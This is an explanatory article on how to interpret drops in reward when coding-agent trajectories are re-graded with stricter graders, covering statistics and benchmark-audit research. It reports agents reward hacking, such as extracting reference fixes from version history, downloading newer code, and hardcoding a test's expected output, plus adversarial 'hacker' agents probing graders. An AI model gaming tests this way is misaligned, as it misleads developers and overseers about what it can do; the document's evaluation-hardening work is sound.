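# Interpreting gaps between original and re-graded reward for agent trajectories

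## What the gap is and what can produce it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps, running commands and editing files until it submits a result. Developers score that work automatically to compare agents and to train them. They sometimes score the same work again with a stricter check, and the average score often falls. The size of that drop sometimes reflects how much the agent cheated, but not always.

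In a hypothetical case, a coding agent has to write a function that sorts a list of customers by surname. Its function passes all three tests that the agent can run. Someone later runs it on a hundred tests that the agent never saw, and it fails one. What does that failure show?

A gap between original and re-graded reward does not, on its own, show much about what produced it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) includes examples of very similar gaps. It gave coding agents programming problems in a workspace that made cheating easy, and held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to a limit of ten. On the 145 problems with unambiguous instructions, three commercial agents produced about nine submissions that passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test (a count inferred from rounded percentages). Human reviewers judged four to be sincere attempts, two to be reward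 hacking (collecting credit through a loophole), and three to be heuristics, programs that work on many inputs without solving the problem in general. Each sincere attempt failed exactly one hidden test. Nine submissions are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the same pattern of passes and failures can have quite different causes.

### Trajectories, rewards and graders

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt: what the agent did, what it saw in response and what it submitted. This record differs from the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that ends by saying a flight is booked, while the result depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

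A grader, also called a verifier, turns the submission into a reward, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. It can be a set of tests, some other program, a language model with a list of criteria, or a person. When a grader runs many tests, the reward depends on how their results are combined. The sorting function's reward drops from 1 to 0.99 under the hidden tests if each test counts equally, but to 0 if every test must pass. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports from Python projects, requires every test to pass.

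The original grader supplied the reward in training or gave the first score. The stricter grader scores the same trajectories afterwards, and its builders have either hardened it against known shortcuts or made it from checks hidden from the agent. The gap is the mean reward under the original grader minus the mean reward under the stricter one. A dropped pass is a trajectory that passed the original grader and failed the stricter one, such as the sorting function under the all-or-nothing rule.

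### Why anyone grades twice

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, starts from the premise that every verifier is a proxy for human intent, which is rarely written down in full. The team's method for making coding tasks shows how the proxy can fail. An automated pipeline takes a past change to a public project and splits it into the repair and its tests, then checks that the tests fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. This shows that the tests can tell one known repair from no repair, but not whether they would reject every wrong repair or accept every other correct one.

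Graders commonly accept submissions that do not do what the task asked (false passes) and reject submissions that do (false failures). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind as SWE-bench Verified, and estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some of its tests enforce implementation details that the instructions never mention, so they reject working code. Others check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes.

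A false pass does more harm in training than in a benchmark, where it makes the score less accurate, because training makes whatever earned the reward more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes the popular training method for reasoning models, in which the model answers each problem several times and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average. Suppose that seven of eight attempts are correctly graded as failures and the eighth gets a false pass. Its reward is 1 against an average of 0.125, so training pushes the model towards the eighth attempt and away from the other seven. The survey also includes an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a deliberately faulty grader gave credit to wrong answers that contained the trigger "python". The model ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, against 85.6% for a model trained with a sound grader.

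It also happens by accident. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run whose score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, with no matching rise on other benchmarks. The task files still contained the project's later version history, and the agent had learned to extract the reference solution from it. The original grader did not flag this, so only a comparison with another measurement, such as a second grader's score, could have revealed the problem.

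### Getting a second score

The method that takes the least work is re-grading, which means running additional or hidden tests on the saved submissions. Everything the agent did stays fixed, and only the verdict can change. Harbor's *Regrade* documents a command for this in Harbor, a framework for running and scoring agents. The user points the command at a finished run and a copy of the task with edited tests. Harbor copies the agent's logs and saved files into a new folder, runs the new grader in a clean environment, and writes a new result beside the old one, which stays unchanged. It does all this without starting the agent, then prints the difference between the results. In the documentation's example, one trial's reward went down, none went up, and the mean reward fell from 1.000 to 0.500. The count of trials that went up also matters, since a new grader can accept work that the old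 one wrongly rejected.

The new grader can only examine what the original run saved, so Harbor refuses to re-grade a trial if a file the new tests need is missing, or if the tests have to inspect the agent's live environment, which no longer exists. It also advises users to treat the result as a prediction of what the trial would have scored. Microsoft's *CLI* reference for its Vally tool and NVIDIA's *Reverify rollouts* describe similar re-grading functions. Re-grading is routine, mostly because running the agent is more expensive than grading it.

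Adding tests does not always make verdicts more accurate. Gupta and Joshi cite an eighty-fold expansion of the tests in HumanEval, an older set of short programming problems, which lowered pass rates by up to 28.9%. They also cite a check on MBPP, a similar set, which found that only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were wrong.

A second method keeps the submissions but changes the kind of grader. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches written by AI agents, without telling them who or what had written each one. METR left the patches unchanged except for removing stray debugging files. A maintainer can refuse a patch because it fails to fix the bug, breaks other code, or is badly written, and the benchmark's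 tests do not measure how well the code is written. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. The same maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that the projects had merged years before. A gap like METR's mixes broken code with working code that a maintainer would still send back, and METR presents it as a warning about how people read benchmark scores.

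In a sealed re-run, the evaluator closes a known shortcut in the environment and has the agent start again with the same task, tests and model. The trajectories are new, so the difference in scores is not, strictly, a gap. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports such an experiment at Cursor, which makes a code editor. His team removed the version history from SWE-Bench Pro tasks and cut off nearly all internet access. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

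Jain's team also had another model audit the trajectories from the unsealed environment. It found that in 63% of its successful solutions, Opus had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. If all of those successes had depended on retrieval, sealing the environment should have lowered the score to about 32%, but it fell only to 73%. The most likely explanation is that Opus could solve many of these bugs unaided and looked up the answer anyway, though some of the fixes may have been in its training data, and Jain calls the network block a best-effort control. Auditing trajectories shows how often an agent took a shortcut, while a sealed re-run gives a better estimate of how often it needed one. The re-run's result also depends partly on chance, since the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

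A sealed re-run is different from replaying the old commands in the repaired environment, though the two are easy to confuse. Replay shows only that the recorded route no longer works. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) found a repair that passed this check even though the protected answer could still be reached another way. They therefore run fresh attempts after each repair and inspect every new pass.

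### Correct output and legitimate process

People tend to confuse whether a passing output is correct with whether the agent produced it by doing the work the task was meant to require. NIST, the US standards institute, reviewed transcripts from SWE-bench Verified and found two instances in which OpenAI's o3 model had consulted a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix. In one of them, it downloaded the latest version of the function. Code copied this way can be correct, since the project's own programmers wrote it, but it doesn't show whether o3 can repair the bug itself.

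Adding more tests will not remove a pass of this kind, because the output is correct. *The Verification Horizon* attributes the difficulty to the fact that such tests examine the final state of the code, which does not show how the agent reached it. Luo and colleagues therefore judge the trajectory. They call a pass "unearned" when it does not reflect the ability the task was meant to measure, and they reserve a harsher label for cases with direct evidence that the agent knowingly exploited something relevant to its grade. Without that evidence, an unearned pass may just mean that the grader was weak.

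The answers can also differ in the opposite direction. An agent can work honestly and do the intended kind of work, but produce a wrong output because it missed an awkward input.

How much the process matters depends on the purpose of the task. Jain points out that some evaluations are meant to test how well an agent uses everything around a real codebase, and there a search through the version history may be part of the job. Gupta and Joshi make a parallel point about reasoning: whether a right answer reached through faulty steps counts as a false positive depends on what the designer set out to reward. A shortcut, then, is any route to reward that skips the work the task was meant to require, whether or not the agent knew it, and to identify one somebody has to say what that work was. The copied fix is a shortcut without being a false pass, because the code does what the task asked. (The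 Qwen Team uses the words differently and counts such cases as false positives "at the behavior level".)

### Four sources of a dropped pass

The sorting function passed its three visible tests and failed a hidden one. Any of these four histories would produce that record:

- Deliberate exploitation: the function put "de Souza" in the wrong place in the third visible test, so the agent knowingly added a line that returns the expected list for that exact input, and a hidden test with "van Dijk" then failed.
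- An ambiguous task: two customers share a surname, the instructions leave the order of ties open, and the hidden test accepts only one order.
- An honest error: the function crashes on an empty list, which the agent never thought to try.
- A false failure: the hidden test's expected list contains a misspelt surname, so it rejects every correct sort.

The misspelling is plausible, since the Qwen Team found tests with typos in their expected output. Ambiguity can also come from a simple omission. Anthropic mentions tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that asked for a script without saying where to save it, even though the tests checked one particular location.

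Real cases do not always fit a single category. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests whether agents can revive abandoned software, describes a submission that passed every hidden check once the investigators renamed a single key in its output, without changing the numerical logic. The agent made a small, honest error if the instructions specified the key's name; otherwise, the fault lies with the task or the grader.

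## Calculating the gap and what the number alone can settle

When two graders each return a pass or a fail, every trajectory falls into one of four groups. Here is an invented set of 1,000 trajectories:

| | Stricter grader passes | Stricter grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original grader passes** | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| **Original grader fails** | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| **Total** | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

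The mean reward is 0.70 under the original grader and 0.60 under the stricter one, so the gap is 0.10, or 10 percentage points. The 600 trajectories that pass both graders raise both means equally, and the 300 that fail both raise neither. Only the trajectories on which the graders disagree affect the gap:

gap = share that only the original grader passes − share that only the stricter grader passes

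Because the gap is a difference, very different tables can produce the same value. A stricter grader that withdrew 140 passes and granted 40 new ones would also produce a gap of 0.10, but it would have changed 180 verdicts instead of 100. Anyone reporting a gap should therefore give the numbers of withdrawn and new passes, as Harbor's summary does.

In practice, re-grading often changes verdicts in both directions. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026), which compares memory systems for AI agents, had one model grade 500 stored answers against lists of requirements, then two others re-grade them with the same prompt. GPT-5 changed 129 fails to passes and 20 passes to fails. GPT-4.1-mini changed 195 fails to passes and 16 passes to fails. Both were more lenient than the first grader, so the gap here is negative.

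The denominator also needs to be stated, because the 100 dropped passes are 10% of all trajectories but 14% of the 700 that the original grader passed. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking emerges in training, calculates the hacking rate only over solutions that passed the visible tests, because an agent that fails every visible test would otherwise appear to have a hacking rate of zero, although it earned no reward to examine.

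### Deriving the gap from error rates

Let *p* be the share of submissions that are truly correct, meaning that they do what the task asked. Let *a* be a grader's false-pass rate, the share of wrong submissions that it passes, and *b* its false-failure rate, the share of correct submissions that it fails. The grader passes all the correct work except what it wrongly fails, plus the wrong work that it lets through:

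$$\text{pass rate} = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

Writing this once for each grader and subtracting gives the gap:

$$\text{gap} = p(b_{\text{strict}} - b_{\text{orig}}) + (1-p)(a_{\text{orig}} - a_{\text{strict}})$$

The *p* term is correct work that only the stricter grader fails, and the (1 − *p*) term is wrong work that only the stricter grader fails. Anyone who reads the gap as a measure of cheating, or even of bad code, assumes that the *p* term is zero.

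The pass-rate equation comes from epidemiology, where it relates the share of positive tests to the share of sick individuals (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012, *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same model to graders used in training. The paper assumes that a grader's error rates are the same for every submission, but acknowledges that real graders break this assumption, for example when a stock phrase makes a false pass more likely.

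The gap formula holds even then, because *a* and *b* can be the average rates on this set of trajectories. But those averages may not apply to another agent, which might use the stock phrase more often.

Correctness in the formula also depends only on the output, so a working fix adds nothing to the gap when both graders pass it, even if the agent copied it from the project's version history.

### Two explanations that fit the same table

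Suppose 600 of the 1,000 submissions are correct, the stricter grader makes no mistakes, and the original grader passes a quarter of the 400 wrong submissions. Suppose instead that 700 are correct, the original grader makes no mistakes, and the stricter grader fails one correct submission in seven.

| | Weak original grader | Faulty stricter grader |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct (*p*) | 0.60 | 0.70 |
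| Original grader's false-pass rate | 100/400 = 0.25 | 0 |
| Stricter grader's false-failure rate | 0 | 100/700 = 1/7 |
| Gap | 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10 | 0.70 × 1/7 = 0.10 |
| The 100 dropped passes | All wrong | All correct |

Both explanations produce exactly the table of verdicts at the start of this section. If the original grader is weak, the developer should stop training on it, but if the stricter grader is faulty, the developer should repair that one and keep the original.

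Any mix of correct and wrong submissions among the dropped passes fits the verdicts equally well. For example, if 40 are wrong and 60 are correct, *p* is 0.66. The true value could even lie outside the range from 0.60 to 0.70, because both graders could be wrong about some of the 600 submissions they both passed or the 300 they both failed.

Collecting more trajectories would not help, because even a million in the same proportions would leave the same choice. Lewis and Torgerson explain that, in general, each unknown requires one independent piece of data. The four groups in the table must add up to 1,000, so they supply only three independent counts, but there are at least five unknowns: *p* and two error rates for each grader.

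The name given to the gap can imply a cause that the number alone doesn't establish. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, subtracts the pass rate on hidden tests from the pass rate on visible ones and calls the result the "reward hacking gap". It states that the gap should be zero if the system genuinely passes all the visible tests. However, a faulty stricter grader could produce a 10-point gap even if no agent had hacked anything.

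### Labelling a sample

The most direct way to choose between the explanations is to take a random sample of the dropped passes and have a reliable reviewer check whether each submission does what the task asked. Even a small sample can rule out an extreme explanation, because a single wrong submission means the stricter grader cannot be responsible for the whole gap.

To divide up the gap, the reviewer only needs to check trajectories on which the graders disagree, because the others don't contribute to it. Suppose the reviewer checks all 100 dropped passes and finds that 70 are wrong and 30 are correct. Then 7 points of the gap are wrong work that the original grader passed, and 3 points are correct work that the stricter grader failed. If the stricter grader had also passed trajectories that the original grader failed, the reviewer would have to label those too and subtract them.

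The same labels would not give the graders' error rates. In medicine, checking only the cases where two tests disagree is called discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against it because it gives biased estimates. Discrepancy analysis misses the cases in which both tests made the same mistake. To estimate error rates, an evaluator needs labels from all the groups, including the 600 undisputed trajectories.

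To estimate false failures with less checking, Cai and colleagues send a random portion of the rejected answers to a second checker and scale up the number it accepts. In the invented example, a reviewer could re-check 40 of the stricter grader's 400 failures. If 10 turned out to be correct, the estimate for all 400 would be 100 false failures, and the false-failure rate would be 100 out of 700.

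That calculation assumes that the second checker is right and that all 600 passes are correct. Cai and colleagues assume that passes are correct because the rule-based maths checkers they study seldom accept a wrong answer. This assumption is much less safe for coding agents, which may have found a way to pass the tests without solving the task.

Another approach is to run the grader on work whose quality is already known. Each of the 200 tasks in *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) pairs a web application that has a real bug with the project's own repair. The grader is an AI agent that operates the application in a browser. Over three runs, its test for the bug wrongly passed 0.2% of the broken versions and wrongly failed about 0.2% of the repaired ones.

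These figures are encouraging, but they come from easy cases. The grader can more easily fail an application that nobody has tried to repair than one with a half-finished repair. One reference repair per application also cannot show how often the grader rejects other working repairs. Lewis and Torgerson note that a test's accuracy depends on the population tested. An evaluator who wants the error rates for an agent's submissions should therefore label a sample of them.

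### Correcting a score with known error rates

Once an evaluator has estimates of *a* and *b*, rearranging the pass-rate equation gives the share of correct work:

$$p = \frac{\text{pass rate} - a}{1 - a - b}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for language models used as graders. For the weak original grader in the example, the estimator corrects a pass rate of 0.70 to (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60, which is the correct rate. The theory in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) requires the labelled sample to be independent of the submissions being scored.

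The formula is unreliable when its denominator, 1 − *a* − *b* (known as Youden's J), is close to 0. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad work equally often. If J is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the pass rate becomes an error of ten percentage points in *p*. The formula can also return a negative share of correct work. Lewis and Torgerson note that the assumed error rates must then be wrong for that population.

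Borrowing error rates from another model is even riskier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how well Mistral Large graded two models' answers to biology questions. J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison in the paper's case study, applying one model's error rates to both models produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign.

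A method called PPI++ performed better in Fiedler's simulations. It takes the share of correct work in the labelled sample and adjusts it based on the difference between the grader's pass rates on the unlabelled and labelled submissions. It generally needs a labelled sample from each model, which is the extra labelling that shared error rates are meant to avoid.

### Estimating error rates without labels

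Epidemiologists often have no perfect test to label who has a disease. Hui and Walter showed that adding tests or groups of patients can sometimes make up for this. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives their rule that *R* tests require at least *R*/(2^(*R*−1) − 1) groups. Two tests need two groups with different disease prevalence, and three tests need only one group.

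A third grader could supply enough counts. Three graders produce eight patterns of passes and failures, and seven of the eight counts are independent. That is enough to match the seven unknowns, which are *p* and two error rates for each grader. Alternatively, an evaluator could use the same two graders on trajectories from a strong agent and a weak one.

Both designs depend on assumptions that graders often violate. One is that, among submissions of the same true quality, a mistake by one grader does not make a mistake by another more likely. A stricter test suite that includes all the original tests breaks this assumption, because a submission that fails an original test must also fail the stricter suite. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that ignoring such dependence can bias estimates of both accuracy and prevalence.

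Adding more graders of the same kind may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judge models amounted to only about two independent votes. Lewis and Torgerson consider independence plausible only for tests that rely on different biology, such as examining tissue by eye and detecting DNA. For code, the nearest equivalent is probably running automated tests and having a person read the patch.

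The two-agent design also assumes that a grader has the same error rates for both agents, and Fiedler's biology results show that this assumption can fail badly. Lewis and Torgerson note that the method can perform very poorly when prevalence is similar across the groups. These methods are useful when labels are impossible to obtain, but someone can usually inspect an agent's submissions, and a modest labelled sample needs fewer assumptions.

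### The interval around a gap

The gap on a given set of saved trajectories is a count, and if both graders are deterministic it has no sampling error. Estimating the gap on other tasks of the same kind introduces uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, handles this by treating the tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool.

Because both graders scored the same trajectories, the calculation should pair their scores. Each trajectory gets a difference of 1 if only the original grader passed it, −1 if only the stricter grader did, and 0 if they agreed. In the invented example, 100 differences are 1 and 900 are 0, which gives a standard deviation of 0.3. Dividing by the square root of 1,000 gives a standard error of 0.95 points and a 95% interval for the gap from 8.1 to 11.9 points.

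Treating the scores of 0.70 and 0.60 as the results of separate experiments gives a standard error of 2.1 points and an interval from 5.8 to 14.2, but this ignores the graders' agreement on 900 trajectories. Changes in both directions also widen the interval, even when the gap is the same. With 140 passes withdrawn and 40 granted, the interval runs from 7.4 to 12.6. The results of a sealed re-run can be paired only by task.

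McNemar's test is the usual way to check whether two sets of paired verdicts differ by more than chance. It ignores the trajectories on which the graders agree and asks whether the remaining verdicts are split more unevenly than coin tosses would be. If *n*₁ trajectories pass only the original grader and *n*₂ pass only the stricter one, the test statistic is:

$$z = \frac{n_1 - n_2}{\sqrt{n_1 + n_2}}$$

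Values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to be due to chance. A split of 100 to 0 gives 10, and a split of 140 to 40 gives about 7.5.

The version of the test can change the p-value noticeably when there are few disagreements. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems in which one method corrects eight of another's errors and introduces one new error. The exact version of the test gives a p-value of 0.039, while the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split, gives 0.021.

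*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared versions of the test across 9,595 scenarios and found the exact version unnecessarily conservative. The paper recommends the mid-p version, whose false positive rate never exceeded the nominal 5% in those scenarios.

McNemar's test is a poor choice when the stricter suite contains all the original tests. New passes are then impossible, so it makes no sense to test whether changes are equally likely in both directions. Four dropped passes and no new ones give an exact p-value of 0.125, which looks inconclusive, although even one dropped pass proves that the stricter suite rejects something the original accepted. The interval is more informative here. Even a significant result shows only that the graders differ, not which of them is right.

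### Several attempts at the same task

The interval from 8.1 to 11.9 assumes that the 1,000 trajectories are independent. Evaluators usually run an agent several times on each task, and one faulty hidden test can make every attempt at its task fail. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents handle memory between sessions, rejects a pooled McNemar test as its main analysis because its three runs of each task share the same hidden requirements and grader. Pooling them would count one task's peculiarity as three pieces of evidence.

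The size of the correction depends on how similar attempts at the same task are. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always in agreement). *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) explains that *m* attempts per task inflate the variance by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, known as the design effect.

Suppose that the 1,000 trajectories are ten attempts at each of 100 tasks. The gap is 10 points in every row of this table:

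| Correlation within a task (ρ) | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent trajectories | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 8.1 to 11.9 points |
| 0.53 | 5.77 | 173 | 5.5 to 14.5 points |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 4.1 to 15.9 points |

The middle value is realistic enough to worry about. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a grader's failures across eight attempts at the same problem, though they add that the problem's difficulty may explain part of it. In the bottom row, the 100 dropped passes come from only ten tasks, each of which lost its passes on all ten attempts.

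Miller gives a formula for the standard error that uses the data directly, so an evaluator does not have to estimate ρ. The evaluator subtracts the gap from each trajectory's difference, adds up the results within each task, squares each task's total, and sums the squares. The standard error is the square root of that sum divided by the number of trajectories. In the bottom row, ten tasks have totals of 9 and the other ninety have totals of −1. The squares add up to 900, so the standard error is 30/1,000, or 3 points. In Miller's own data, the standard error on a reading-comprehension benchmark was three times as large with clustering as without it.

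Significance tests need the same care. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* compares patients' answers to several questions with their relatives' answers, and uses a version of McNemar's test that Durkalski and colleagues adapted for grouped answers like these. In the bottom row, this version reduces the squared test statistic from 100 to 10. That is still strong evidence that the graders differ, but it now rests on ten tasks, few enough that a reviewer could read them all.

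Verdicts can also cluster within a single submission. In *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, each answer has to meet several requirements, so 500 answers yield about 1,190 verdicts per grader. Those answers come from only 20 scenarios. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) re-grades papers written by AI agents item by item, but it uses the whole submission as its unit when it tests whether two judges differ.

### Running the same grader twice

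Some verdicts change even when the grader stays the same, because tests can time out and grading models can give different answers to the same prompt. To measure this noise, an evaluator runs the original grader again on the same saved submissions and makes another two-by-two table. The disagreement in that table is the baseline for the comparison with the stricter grader.

The second grading run should cover every trajectory, including those that failed the first. Suppose a grader is accurate except that its tests time out at random on one run in twenty, and that 737 submissions are correct. About 700 pass and 37 time out. On the second run, about 35 of the 700 time out and 35 of the 37 pass, so about 700 pass again and the gap is zero. An evaluator who re-graded only the 700 passes would see 35 fail and none recover, and might conclude that the agent had exploited the grader 35 times.

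If a stricter suite contains all the original tests and every test must pass, no submission should fail the original suite but pass the stricter one. Any trajectory that does points to flaky tests or a mistake in the setup.

If someone applies a stricter grader months after the original run, part of the gap may also come from changes in the environment. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) cites evidence that network access, computing resources and installed package versions can all affect tests, and mentions that website changes broke some checkers in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use. Running both graders again on the same day, in the same environment, removes most of this problem.

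People can also repeat runs until they get the answer they prefer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) accepts retries for infrastructure faults only if the record shows that the submission and the grader were identical each time and that the environment differed. It calls retrying a deterministic test in the same way "score-shopping". It also recommends recording every attempt, since the number of tries needed for a pass is a sign of the grader's health.

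However, a model can grade consistently and still be wrong. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge ten times whether each answer in a set matched a reference. On the subset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a model that misjudged an answer once tended to misjudge it again, so each model's ten judgments contained only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

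This limits attempts to infer error rates from repeated verdicts without labels. Zhang and Martinez tested a standard statistical model that assumes the repeats are independent. Its 95% intervals for the false-pass rate missed the value from human labels in all 42 settings. A model that allows for correlation raised coverage to 90% on the balanced data, but it needs at least five verdicts per item to work in almost all cases. It cannot work when the repeats always agree, as they do with a deterministic test suite.

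### Partial scores and different test suites

The two-by-two table only works for pass/fail grades, but many graders give fractional scores. Suppose the 100 trajectories that lost their pass each fail one of 100 hidden tests, and the other 900 score the same under both graders. The gap is 10 points if a trajectory must pass every test to get credit, and 0.1 points if its score is the fraction of tests it passes.

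Such near misses do occur. *TeamBench* (2026), which compares teams and individuals on shared tasks, re-graded 40 human sessions by running the saved files through the script it uses to grade agents. Several team sessions scored between 0.86 and 0.88, one test short of a pass.

With all-or-nothing scoring, one faulty test can create a large gap, while partial scoring can hide a serious failure among many easy tests. Evaluators can avoid relying on either by reporting how many tests were failed by each trajectory that originally passed but failed on re-grading. McNemar's test does not apply to fractional scores, but Miller's paired standard error does, whether or not the data are clustered.

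The gap is harder to interpret when the stricter suite replaces the original tests instead of adding to them. In *SpecBench*'s database example, the visible tests check three kinds of query separately, and the hidden tests combine them. An agent could implement all three honestly and still make a mistake in how they interact, so some of the gap may reflect harder tests.

With separate suites, a submission can also fail the original tests and pass the stricter ones. The original suite may have wrongly rejected good work, or the new tests may miss a fault. Some evaluators might count a submission as a strict pass only if it passes both suites, which rules out new passes by definition. In the example with 140 passes withdrawn and 40 granted, that rule would raise the gap from 10 points to 14, even though the test results would be the same.

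## Testing whether the stricter grader fails good work

There are four ways to check whether the stricter grader fails correct work, roughly in order of cost:

1. Run the task's reference solution.
2. Run several correct solutions that different people or models wrote independently.
3. Change a correct solution in ways that preserve its meaning, and see whether the verdict changes.
4. Have people judge a sample of the dropped passes.

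A failure in any of the first three checks usually means that the grader or its setup is faulty. If all three pass, the evaluator still needs the fourth, because agents write solutions that nobody thought to try.

### Why a passing reference solution is weak evidence

Running the stricter grader on the reference solution, usually the project's own fix, takes minutes and catches gross errors in the grader. In the sorting example, the hidden test with the misspelt surname would fail the reference solution too, so the evaluator would find the mistake at once.

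A pass is much less informative, because people often write the tests around the reference. Aggarwal and Hu point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) that programmers wrote most of SWE-bench Verified's tests to confirm one particular fix, not to accept every working one. One task asks the agent to stop a date widget in Django, a Python web framework, from crashing when a request contains an enormous year. The test requires the widget to return exactly "0-0-0", which the instructions never mention. An agent could reasonably stop the crash by returning the submitted values, as the widget already does for other invalid dates, but it would fail the test.

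The stricter tests are tied even more closely to the reference when a model writes them. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), which studies whether language models can fix real bugs with machine-checked proofs, an auditing model writes new tests, and a test counts only if the agent's patch fails it and the reference passes it. This audit overturned 26.8% of the patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified. Many of those patches may well be wrong, but running the reference on the new tests can't show whether the tests fail correct patches, because any test the reference failed has already been discarded.

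The reference and the tests can also share a mistake. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, describes a task with this problem from a project called flipt. The project's programmers had made the operator "is not one of" behave the same as "is one of". They fixed this later, but the benchmark had taken its tests from the faulty change. One test gives the operator the value 3 and a list that does not contain 3, and expects the answer "false", so the faulty code passes and a correct implementation fails.

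### Correct solutions by other authors

Solutions by people or models that have seen neither the tests nor the reference are a better check, but the evaluator needs quite a few of them. If a grader rejects one correct solution in ten, five correct solutions will all pass 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and it takes 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one rejection. Ten passes out of ten rule out only false-failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence.

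Even these figures assume that the solutions are independent. Ten attempts by the same model may all take the same approach, in which case they test the grader little better than one attempt would.

In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this check to model-written tests. They collected 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches for 619 tasks from many coding agents' runs, then had models write a test suite for each task. On average across tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's suites rejected 88.6% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. On 59.3% of tasks, its suite failed the broken code and passed the reference, the two versions that evaluators usually check. The suite also gave the right verdict on every other patch for only 9.2% of all tasks.

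One of these tasks concerns Caddy, a web server that crashed on startup if its default setting listed more than one network address. GPT-5.6 Sol's test failed the broken code and passed the reference. It also required an error message when the setting was empty, although neither the instructions nor the official tests do. The test accepted only 49.1% of the correct patches.

"Correct" here means that a patch passed the benchmark's official tests. Lu and colleagues first removed tasks whose official tests looked weak or too closely tied to one implementation, but some of the patches they call correct may still contain bugs that a new test rightly catches. Using this definition to explain a gap would be circular, because the original grader accepted every dropped pass, so every dropped pass would count as a false failure. Known-good solutions need some other evidence that they are good, such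 as review by a person.

### The solver in the hacker-fixer loop

An evaluator can also test for false failures while making the grader stricter. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, use three AI agents for this. The hacker tries to pass the grader without doing the task, and the fixer edits the grader to block whatever worked. The solver then attempts the task honestly against the edited grader. If the solver passes, the system keeps the edit. Otherwise, the system undoes the edit and gives the fixer a record of the failure for its next try.

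Without the solver, the fixer could block every shortcut by rejecting almost everything. Something close to this happened on KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write fast code for graphics processors. To save time, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with the reference solution. The fixer's edits broke a standard function for loading custom code, one that the task's instructions show how to use. The reference solution kept passing because it never calls that function.

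They then scored the same 49 honest solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro with successive versions of the grader. The original grader had accepted 98% of them, but the version from the eighth round accepted none. A later round happened to fix most of this, but the final version again accepted none. This was re-grading in the strict sense, and it produced a gap of 98 percentage points on solutions from an agent that nobody had asked to cheat. The success rate of deliberate attacks had fallen to 0%, so someone who looked only at the attacks would have thought the new grader was perfect.

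The false rejections were easy to fix once noticed. Zhong and colleagues showed the fixer the honest solutions its grader had rejected and asked it to relax the defences responsible. The grader then accepted 98% of the honest solutions again, and the attacks still failed.

On 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where the loop used a real solver, the loss was smaller. The share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, the agent has to debug a logistic regression. The fixer added a test that compares the submission's gradients with those of a reference, which stops agents from faking a successful run. But the test also fails agents that add regularization, a standard technique that changes the gradients. Some of the honest attempts may have contained mistakes that the original grader missed, so the 11-point drop may overstate how much good work the stricter grader fails.

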